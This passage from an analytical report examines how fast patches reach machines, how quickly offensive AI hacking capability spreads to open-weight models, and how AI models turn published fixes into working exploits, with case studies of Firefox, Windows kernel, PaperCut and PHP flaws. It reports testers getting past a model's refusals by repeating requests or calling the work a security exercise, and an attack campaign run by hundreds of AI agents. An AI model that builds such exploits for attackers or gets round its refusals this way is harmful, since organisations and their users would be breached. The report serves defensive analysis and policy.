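The early figures mostly reflect the fast machines, almost all of which are patched within two months. After that, nearly every unpatched machine is a slow one. Cutting the fast machines' half-life from 10 days to 5 would improve the company's average, but the company would still reach 99% patched on day 864. Cutting the slow machines' half-life from 200 days to 100 would move that date to day 432.

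The slow fifth of machines also accounts for most of the harm. If attackers are present throughout, slow machines account for 83% of the days of exposure added up across all machines. Qualys reports a similar real case, Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that became public in 2022. The average organisation had about 400 affected machines. Of the total exposure after disclosure, 70% came after day 23, by which time the median organisation had finished patching.

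Two groups are still too few to match the 2025 records, in which the half-life keeps rising all year. Real populations probably contain many speeds and some machines that will never be patched. Between days 280 and 364, the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%. Qualys concludes that these instances have stopped moving through the normal process, which would put the coverage ceiling not far above 91%. The ceiling isn't fixed, since only 5.1% remained open after a year in the 2024 records. After a year, a defence that needs 95% coverage would have been 0.1 percentage points short on the 2024 curve and 4 points short on the 2025 curve.

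Differences between machines are only one possible explanation. The records combine many flaws, some much harder to fix than others, and administrators may lose interest in an old flaw once new ones arrive. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a reminder may help with a forgotten patch but won't help a machine that cannot run the new version.

Some published figures leave out instances that are still open. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was nine days in 2025, but Qualys calculated that median only from instances that were eventually closed. An earlier chapter of the same report says 12% of instances were open after 90 days, compared with 21% in the table above, apparently because it also counts only instances that were eventually closed.

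### Why the last machines are slow

Some of the reasons are technical. An administrator must test each patch and find an hour when the server can be offline, and a hospital or factory may have few such hours. Vendors also go out of business or stop supporting old products, which leaves even a diligent owner with nothing to install. Farhang and colleagues found that Google's fixes for newer Android versions often concerned flaws that were probably also in older versions that no longer received updates.

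Limited money and attention also delay fixes. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call the slowest companies "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, employ few security staff and have trouble installing patches quickly. The cause is partly inertia, but Murphy and Stone also think neglect has often been a fairly sensible gamble, because vulnerable companies far outnumber the skilled criminals who could attack them. A company that escapes attack one year sees no reason to spend more on security the next.

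The main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government alerted Equifax, whose staff circulated the warning and began patching at once. They finished within days but missed one application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in on 13 May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. By then they had taken the records of about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a reliable inventory of machines, but Equifax had put neither in place. Equifax had probably patched most of its copies of Struts. The attack succeeded because nobody knew where the remaining copy was, and patching the known machines faster would not have helped.

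Murphy and Stone argue that AI will make it riskier for companies to gamble on not being attacked. If an AI system can pick targets and carry out most of an attack, criminals can go after companies that were previously not worth their time. Those companies' risk can rise even if their patching gets no worse. They expect many of these firms to invest in security only after an attack has hurt them.

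The economic argument is plausible, but their evidence on how many companies are in this position is weaker. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. This supports the claim that many firms give patching little thought, but having a policy is a poor measure of how long a firm's machines stay exposed. A small firm with no policy may be fully patched within days because its laptops update automatically, while a large firm with a strict policy may overlook a server, as Equifax did.

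If companies put off patching because they are betting they won't be attacked, they should patch faster once they see others being attacked, as some administrators in Rescorla's study did. Higher fines or insurance premiums might have the same effect before an attack. These incentives can shorten the long delays that come from indifference, but they will do less for machines that have no supported update.

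### Have AI tools shortened uptake?

Records to the end of 2025 show no sign that fixes are reaching machines faster. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Its patching figures, quoted in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), come from 13,000 organisations. These organisations had completely fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43.

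Part of the rise in the median may come from Verizon comparing a narrower group in one year with a broader one in the next, since ASIS International reports the same 32-day figure for edge devices alone. But patching also slowed in the Qualys records, which use one method throughout. The share of instances still open after 28 days rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, following two years of improvement.

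Administrators closed 480 million instances in 2025, up from 285 million the year before, but the total they faced grew by 78%. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the median organisation in Verizon's data had about 50% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with than a year earlier. The limit was **remediation throughput**, the rate at which an organisation can check vulnerabilities, fix them and roll out the fixes. When throughput is the limit, every additional patch lengthens the half-life of the rest, and AI is now adding to the backlog. The deadline formula leaves out this effect because it gives each patch its own half-life, regardless of how many others are waiting.

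The average time from detecting a flaw to closing it fell from 32.0 days to 23.6, which does not necessarily mean that fixes got faster. The average counts only closed instances, and the share still open at the end of the observation period rose from 3.6% to 8.9%. Leaving out more of the slowest cases lowers the average even if nobody works faster.

In each of the four years on record, between 58% and 63% of instances were still open a week after detection. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports Verizon's suggestion that this may be a "speed of light" for patching by people who must assess each flaw, wait for a maintenance period and obtain approval. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can go faster, but works for Qualys, which sells such automation. Four years of similar figures from Qualys customers do not establish a limit. The company's figures for office computers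 do support the general point, since patching there is largely automatic and the median is under 14 days.

It is still unclear whether AI agents can bring servers closer to that speed. They could plausibly test patches overnight, search for forgotten machines and draft approval requests, but they cannot free up time in a hospital's schedule or produce an update for a product whose maker has closed. All of these data predate the strongest current models, as Verizon (2026) acknowledged. The first edition of its report that could show those models' effect will cover November 2025 to October 2026 and, on the usual schedule, will be published in spring 2027.

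## How fast does an offensive capability reach many actors?

Whether a patch half-life of one month or six months is short enough depends on the capability clock, the time a hacking ability takes to spread from the frontier to everybody else. In recent tests, the best open-weight models were mostly two to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Attackers then need some time to start using a new open-weight model, though its safeguards hardly slow them down.

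### Routes to a capability

A rival can develop the capability independently by training its own model. The first developer can't prevent this, but it takes a great deal of computing and skilled staff. Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, needs fewer resources. It works best for abilities the stronger model displays freely. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was much weaker at building exploits than the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If that is right, the weakness may arise because American models refuse many requests for attack code, which leaves little of it in the outputs used for training.

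Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) gets the whole capability at once and can run it without the developer's monitoring. But an intelligence service that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so a theft may add only one new holder. An open-weight release gives the model to everyone on the same day, and nobody can withdraw the weights afterward. A customer can also spread access to many people by opening accounts and selling their use to buyers the developer would turn away. The developer can close these accounts when it finds them.

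The route therefore affects the shape of the attackers' curve as well as its date. Independent development adds attackers a few at a time. An open-weight release makes the S-shaped curve much steeper, so the simplest model, with its single date B, becomes a closer approximation.

Falling running costs let more people use a capability once they have it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of long simulated attacks on a company network. One attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are both Chinese open-weight models. V4-Pro got less far into the network, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus.

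### Why a fixed capability becomes cheaper

Independent development gets easier because the cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives two causes. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years. Researchers have also found training methods that need less computing for the same result. In image recognition, the amount needed halved about every nine months.

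Together, these rates would halve the cost every six and a half months. The actual cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving roughly every six months.

If a capability costs C to train when it first appears, and the cost halves every τ months, an organisation that can spend only s has to wait

wait = τ × log₂(C / s)

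With a τ of 6.5 months, an organisation with a tenth of the original budget waits 22 months for the capability, one with a hundredth waits 43, and one with a thousandth waits 65. Pilz and colleagues call this spread to smaller budgets the access effect.

The same progress also has a performance effect, because a fixed budget buys a more capable model each year. If the first developer keeps its budget constant, then by the time an organisation with a tenth of that budget matches the developer's original model, the developer's budget buys the equivalent of ten times as much training as it did originally. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* illustrates this with a small company that reaches a dangerous capability X after the largest investor has reached a more dangerous capability Y. The large investor reaches each capability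 first, but the small company eventually reaches it too.

The argument assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that nobody uses anyone else's model. But the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some methods secret, which lengthens their lead. A performance ceiling shortens that lead, because smaller developers catch up once extra ability stops being useful. Parts of hacking may have such a ceiling, since an exploit that works every time leaves little to improve. Some dangerous capabilities also don't need a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

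Language models seem to spread faster than the image-recognition figures imply. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148.2 and used about an eleventh of the computing, although Epoch AI marks its estimate of GPT-5's computing as speculative. If training methods halved the computing needed every nine months, an elevenfold saving would take more than two and a half years. Methods for language models may improve faster than that, Moonshot may have learned from its competitors' models, or GPT-5 may have used more computing than its score required. The formula explains why capabilities spread, but measured lags are a better basis for predicting B.

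### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the lag between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the date when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this for general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* instead compare the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need.

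AISI tests models' hacking skills with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. The 70 narrow tasks in this comparison cover skills such as finding flaws and breaking ciphers, at levels from technically minded beginner to expert with ten years' experience. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

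| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | average, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter comparison | Epoch AI |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days at release | Raschka |
| Length of general tasks | fitted trend | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
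| Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 months | AISI |
| Length of hacking tasks | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5.7 months | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* |

The general figures differ partly because researchers measure the lag differently. Epoch AI averages it over every day, including long stretches without a new open-weight model. Raschka measures it on the day a model's weights are released, when it is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The deadline formula needs the time that a fixed level of ability takes to spread, which is closer to Raschka's measure. But 64 days is the shortest lag for any level of ability that Kimi K3.1 Pro made available, and levels just above the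 previous best open-weight model took longer to reach an open-weight model.

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers of closed models also withhold some of their best models, so the first model to reach a given score may have existed well before any public release. AISI built its own hacking tests, which makes tuning a less likely explanation for the short lags it found.

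General ability is also an unreliable guide to hacking ability. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint UK-US test in which models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Within weeks, however, GLM-5.3 appeared and could build working exploits without help. An average lag can therefore hide sudden jumps, and one company's release can make a capability available to everyone.

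The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in 2026. But Epoch AI's measure of the lag in general capabilities averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and has since grown to four. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

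A similar extrapolation has already failed. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend in one popular index to predict that the gap would reach zero on that date, although the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models four to seven months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The risk to an unpatched machine, though, depends on when attackers reach the level needed to break into it.

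A lag of four to seven months is about 122 to 213 days. In the illustrative example with a 30-day half-life, defenders would miss the 95% target by about three weeks if the lag were 122 days, and would barely reach 99% if it were 213. The uncertainty in the lag alone can therefore change whether the defence is in time.

### From release to use

Most attackers can't use a model well on the day its weights are released. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. That is as much memory as almost fifty high-end gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. An organised group can rent the hardware, and AISI's prices suggest that this need not cost much. Hardware is more of an obstacle for a lone attacker who doesn't want to leave traces with a hosting company.

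Skill takes longer to acquire. On The Last Ones, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it network access. The test has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attacker to find. None of these tests measures how many weeks a criminal group needs to learn to run a real campaign with a new model, so the delay between release and widespread attacks is the least certain part of B.

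Agent software, which lets a model run commands, keep notes and try again, also takes time to build, but it can keep improving after a model's release and make the model more dangerous than it was on its first day. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at first succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the figure rose to 10.5 hours. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the study's recent rate. Part of it may come simply from retrying, which attackers can also do. AISI did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

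Safeguards on open-weight models add little delay. A developer can't monitor or ban people who run a model on their own machines, and AISI says people with the weights can often easily undo training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to undo this training in DeepSeek V4-Pro, because it refused tasks only occasionally and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

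### Leaving the skill out of the model

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, says that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the text and the trial-and-error exercises used to train the model. Moonshot wanted to weaken the model's ability to find and exploit flaws while keeping its general programming skill.

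Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left about five sixths of the improvement since K3 in place. If Moonshot's progress had been steady over the three months between the two announcements, the cuts would have set the model back by a little over two weeks. The last few points are probably harder to gain than the first, so the setback may be longer. On a test of AI coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Exploiting software draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which would explain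 why so much hacking ability survived.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that push the limit of cyber capability further. By its own account it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash already scored higher than the released version of K3.1 Pro. But an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download V4.1-Flash instead, so one company's restraint delays attackers only if its competitors show the same restraint. Filtering the training data may last longer as a safeguard than training a model to refuse, because someone who wants the missing skill has to collect attack material and train a very large model on it. It is unclear how much material and training this would take.

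### Is delay worth buying?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. Toner treats their proposal as an unusually clear version of the common argument that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. On this view, some people will certainly try, society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions, so the only way to manage the danger is to prevent such people from getting the models.

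Toner accepts every step of the argument except the conclusion, because controls become easier to evade and more intrusive as a fixed capability gets cheaper. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from running eight in a basement. She also criticises supporters of open models who consider the matter settled once they have shown that controls would fail, since the danger remains.

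She suspects that part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to hold a more modest position close to her own. They want, for example, to hold back open releases of new capabilities for a year or two, prevent China from stealing American models and give defenders a head start. Many also worry at least as much about losing control of AI as about misuse.

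Heim and Pilz take a similar middle position. They expect capabilities to spread whatever the leading companies do, but think governments may sometimes be right to delay this, for instance by limiting irresponsible groups' access to computing power. Pilz and colleagues would go further where attack has a lasting advantage over defence. Their example is a model that designs toxic agents, for which even a much better model may not find cures. Extra months help little when defenders have nothing to build, so the case for long restrictions is strongest there. Most software flaws can be patched, so a delay of a few months can do real good, mainly for defenders who already patch quickly.

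Delaying the release of open weights also delays their benefits. With open weights, a hospital or a company can run a model without sending its data to anyone, and researchers can study the model's inner workings. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software for flaws. A ban on open weights would give up these benefits, but a restriction on hacking skill alone, like Moonshot's, preserves most of them.

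Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open-weight releases in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American releases alone would have done little to delay the spread of offensive capability. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download, was 93 days behind.

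## How quickly can a published fix be turned into an attack?

AI models can now turn many published fixes into working attacks in an hour to two days, often for one or two thousand dollars in computing. Most machines take weeks to receive the same fixes.

An attacker who starts from a patch doesn't have to search through perhaps millions of lines of code for a flaw that may not be there. Even so, turning a patch into an attack was slow until recently. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

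Defenders also study published fixes. On 28 April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a control panel that web-hosting companies use, warned those companies of a serious flaw and released a repaired version about four hours later. rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes* describes how a team of defenders took the repaired version apart that evening and wrote filters to block attacks. Exploit code was public 27 hours after the first warning.

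### Why the average is negative

The **time to exploit** is the time between a vulnerability's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. The best-known series comes from Mandiant and its parent company, Google. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. AlgeriaTech News gives the 2024 figure as −1 day, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the latest figure at −7 days.

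The average time from disclosure to attack can be negative because some attackers find a flaw before the software's maker does, and a few very early attacks can outweigh many later ones. A hosting company saw attempts to exploit the cPanel flaw about 64 days before the public warning, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). Amazon recorded an attempt on flaws in the PHP programming language four days before their disclosure. Digital Today reports attacks on two programming tools, Marimo and Langflow, about 10 and 20 hours after disclosure. These four cases average −17 days, although two of the attacks came after disclosure. Without cPanel, the average is about −1 day.

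The average therefore doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting patches faster or using more zero-days. The difference matters because installing patches faster doesn't stop an attack that comes before the patch. A count of flaws is less sensitive to extreme cases. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026*, looked at 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day the flaw entered the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, up from 23.6% in 2024. For the other 71%, the first known attack came later, so defenders had at least some time.

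The catalogue date is an imperfect starting point. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, that some flaws also appear in public advisories. The cPanel flaw entered the catalogue more than a day after the first warning. The date of the first attack is also uncertain, because earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

All these figures cover only exploited flaws, which made up barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). Most flaws have no known attack, so an average of −7 days does not mean that attackers usually reach a flaw a week before its patch. But an administrator can't know in advance which flaws will be exploited. The exploited share fell from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The number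 of exploited flaws rose by 10% over the previous six months, but the number of published flaws grew faster.

AI probably explains little of the fall to −7 days, because the models that write exploits well arrived only in 2026. Experiments are better evidence of what those models have changed.

### Six Firefox releases

Ament and colleagues tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 during Firefox's patch gap. For each Firefox version, they gave the model only the information that was public when that version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model had 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. An attacker could use the same method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

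GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues had described the work as a security exercise, as a real attacker also could, and no company hosting the model blocked it.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including early trials and building a realistic offline test environment. A criminal group would also have to do some of this work, but only once. Spread over a year of weekly releases, $100,000 comes to about $2,000 per release, which an organised group could afford but an amateur working alone probably could not.

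A more important limit is that the published fixes alone were not enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. The browser has several layers of protection, and every successful attack on those versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with an unpublished flaw, or zero-day. Ament and colleagues reported the zero-day to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Later attacks should be harder because an attacker now needs a replacement. The experiment therefore shows how fast an attacker can work with both a fresh patch and a usable zero-day, but it is weaker evidence of how fast one can work with a patch alone.

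The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that a result for one browser may not hold for another.

Anthropic's earlier tests used a stronger model on an easier target. Xiao and colleagues tested models on 18 Firefox fixes, using only the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs website code. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours. Anthropic's publicly available models were much better at triggering a flaw than at exploiting it. Claude Opus 4.8 could make the engine crash in the right place for 11 of the 18 flaws but built only two exploits. Counting crashes would therefore greatly overstate most models' ability to build exploits at the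 time.

### Closed source code

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, whereas Microsoft keeps the Windows source code secret. Microsoft distributes patches in compiled form, which computers can run but people find very hard to read, and this used to slow down anyone trying to learn from a patch.

Xiao and colleagues tested how well AI models could turn patches into attacks, using 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models received the compiled files from before and after each patch, Microsoft's public notice and a rough reconstruction of the code made with standard tools. To succeed, a model had to start from an ordinary user's account on a test machine and gain full control. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours and built eight complete exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

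No other model in the test built one. Keeping source code secret therefore still seemed to hold back weaker models in June 2026. Ament and colleagues have not tried open-weight models on compiled patches. The Windows flaws are also of limited use by themselves because the attacker must already have an account on the machine.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Such ratings reflect which flaws human specialists find worth exploiting, and administrators use them to decide what to patch first. If an exploit costs $2,000, attackers may start using flaws they previously ignored. VulnCheck's figures through mid-2026 don't show this yet.

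### PaperCut

On 27 August 2026 the makers of PaperCut, which organisations use to manage printing, released emergency patches for two flaws. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. The largest known campaign began only after the patches came out. GreyNoise's *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* gives an unusually exact timeline because GreyNoise was already watching the attacker's server.

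| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker downloads the advisory and the old and new versions of PaperCut |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Hundreds of AI agents begin the main campaign, entering 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, bringing the total to at least 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries |

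The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and worked from PaperCut's installers. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* independently traced the campaign to the attacker's exposed files, which recorded AI-assisted work from the first research to the retries. The attacker also searched the internet for existing exploit code, so it is harder to say how much of the exploit came from the model's analysis of the patch.

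The attacker did not start for four days, then took four hours to get from download to first break-in. If half of the remaining unpatched systems were patched every 30 days, about 11% of systems would have had the patch when the main campaign began on day 5. Official statistics list PaperCut with a negative time to exploit, but all 440 victims of this campaign could have avoided it by installing the patch within four days. Breaking in was also easier than taking full control of a network, which GreyNoise saw the attacker do at only 12 organisations. A Cloudflare filter stopped at least one attack.

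### The PHP flaws

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. In August 2026 researchers found two flaws in it that could let an outsider take over a web server, and they agreed to keep the flaws secret until the patches came out on 21 October. On 17 October, three days before details leaked on a public forum, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them. Moses writes on Amazon's security blog that the attempt came through a commercial anonymity service. Nobody has established how the attacker knew about the flaws.

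Exploitation attempts rose sharply once the patches were out. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, quotes figures from the head of Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions.

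Most of these attempts may have been harmless. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) reports 209,276 attempts on GreyNoise's decoys by 28 October, of which only two were confirmed successes. Both came from one address on 28 October, a week after the patches. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports successful attacks on real targets, with 24 compromised firewalls and victims in four countries. The time to exploit for these flaws is −4 days if measured from the patch to the first attempt, but it may be positive if measured to the first successful attack.

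The official patches cover PHP 8.2 and later, but the flaws go back to version 5.4, which is more than ten years old. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. Publishing the fix showed attackers where the flaws were on these servers too. Their owners had no official patch to install and had to move to a newer version of PHP, which can break an old website.

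### What publication does to exposure

The deadline model can turn these delays into days of exposure. Suppose a fix becomes public g days before it ships to users, attackers need e days to build an exploit from it, and the half-life after shipping is h. If every machine eventually gets the patch, the average number of days a machine spends open to a working exploit is

exposure = (g − e) + 1.44 × h, if the exploit is ready before the fix ships

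exposure = 1.44 × h × 2^(−(e − g)/h), if it is ready afterwards

The table compares an exploit that takes a month to develop with one that takes a day. It uses invented half-lives of 3 days for a browser that updates itself and 30 days for a server that somebody has to patch by hand. Multiplying a half-life by 1.44 gives the average wait. The 19-day gap is the median for the Firefox fixes in Xiao and colleagues' study.

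| System | Days public before shipping (g) | Exposure, 30-day exploit | Exposure, 1-day exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 19 | 0.3 days | 22.3 days |
| Browser | 7 | under 0.1 | 10.3 days |
| Browser | 0 | under 0.1 | 3.4 days |
| Server | 0 | 21.6 days | 42.3 days |

When attackers needed a month to build an exploit, a browser maker could leave fixes in public view for weeks with almost no added risk to its users. When an exploit takes a day, those weeks make up most of the users' exposure. For the server, the change from a month to a day roughly doubles the exposure. Cutting the time further, from a day to an hour, would add less than one more day of exposure.

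In both cases, exposure peaks about a day after publication. Until then, only people who found the flaw themselves or heard about it early can use it. By then, anyone with a capable model and some money can, and almost no machines have the patch. Exposure then falls as owners install it. This doesn't mean makers should withhold fixes for good, because an unpatched flaw stays open to whoever finds it next, and AI is making such finds more common.

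### Closing the patch gap

Mozilla and Google now release browser updates every week. In the table, shortening the gap from 19 days to 7 cuts exposure by more than half. Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly releases are fast enough, given that their exploits took under two days. Weekly releases also leave less time to catch a faulty update. A volunteer who maintains a small library may lack Mozilla's paid staff and automatic update system, and each extra release takes up an evening.

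Ament and colleagues also suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would eliminate the gap. This conflicts with how open-source projects normally work, where outsiders can see each change before release and point out mistakes. Only the few people allowed to see a private fix can check it. The project also needs a private copy of its testing system. Makers of other products built on the same code must either receive the fix late or be told about it in advance, and each additional organisation that knows makes a leak more likely.

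Keeping a patch private also protects users only until its release. The PHP developers kept their patches private until then, and the mass attacks started within an hour of release. Software that depends on a library can stay vulnerable for much longer, since the Java packages described earlier took a median of 151 days to adopt a fix that was already available. Private development therefore helps most where updates are automatic, as in browsers.

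Another of their suggestions is to avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws, but one of the flaws must then stay open for longer. A reader's comment under Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) mentions proposals for open-source projects, including continuous releases and "virtual patching", in which a filter in front of a server blocks the attack until the owner installs the real patch. The Cloudflare filter in the PaperCut campaign worked this way.

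Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws by rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages such as Rust. This prevents a large class of programming mistakes, so there is no need for patches that would point attackers to them. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of flaw would remain. Rewriting a mature program can take years, and a volunteer project with a backlog of urgent reports may have nobody free to start.

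## Why did WannaCry, NotPetya and Log4Shell succeed when fixes existed?

The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya did not have to work out an exploit from the patch, because one was already public. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in SMB, the part of Windows that shares files between computers (*MS17-010*, 2017). In April, according to MS-ISAC's *Cyber Alert* (2017), a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for that flaw. The WannaCry worm used EternalBlue on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and the NotPetya worm followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java library, became public in December 2021, and attacks began before most owners knew whether they had the library.

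Late patching only partly explains why these attacks succeeded. In the British health service, WannaCry mostly hit machines that could have been patched but weren't. NotPetya spread mainly with stolen passwords, a method the patch did not block. With Log4Shell, owners had a fix within a day of disclosure but could not find the copies of Log4j that needed it.

The table sets the events of 2017 beside the coverage that the deadline formula gives for a 30-day half-life and no ceiling.

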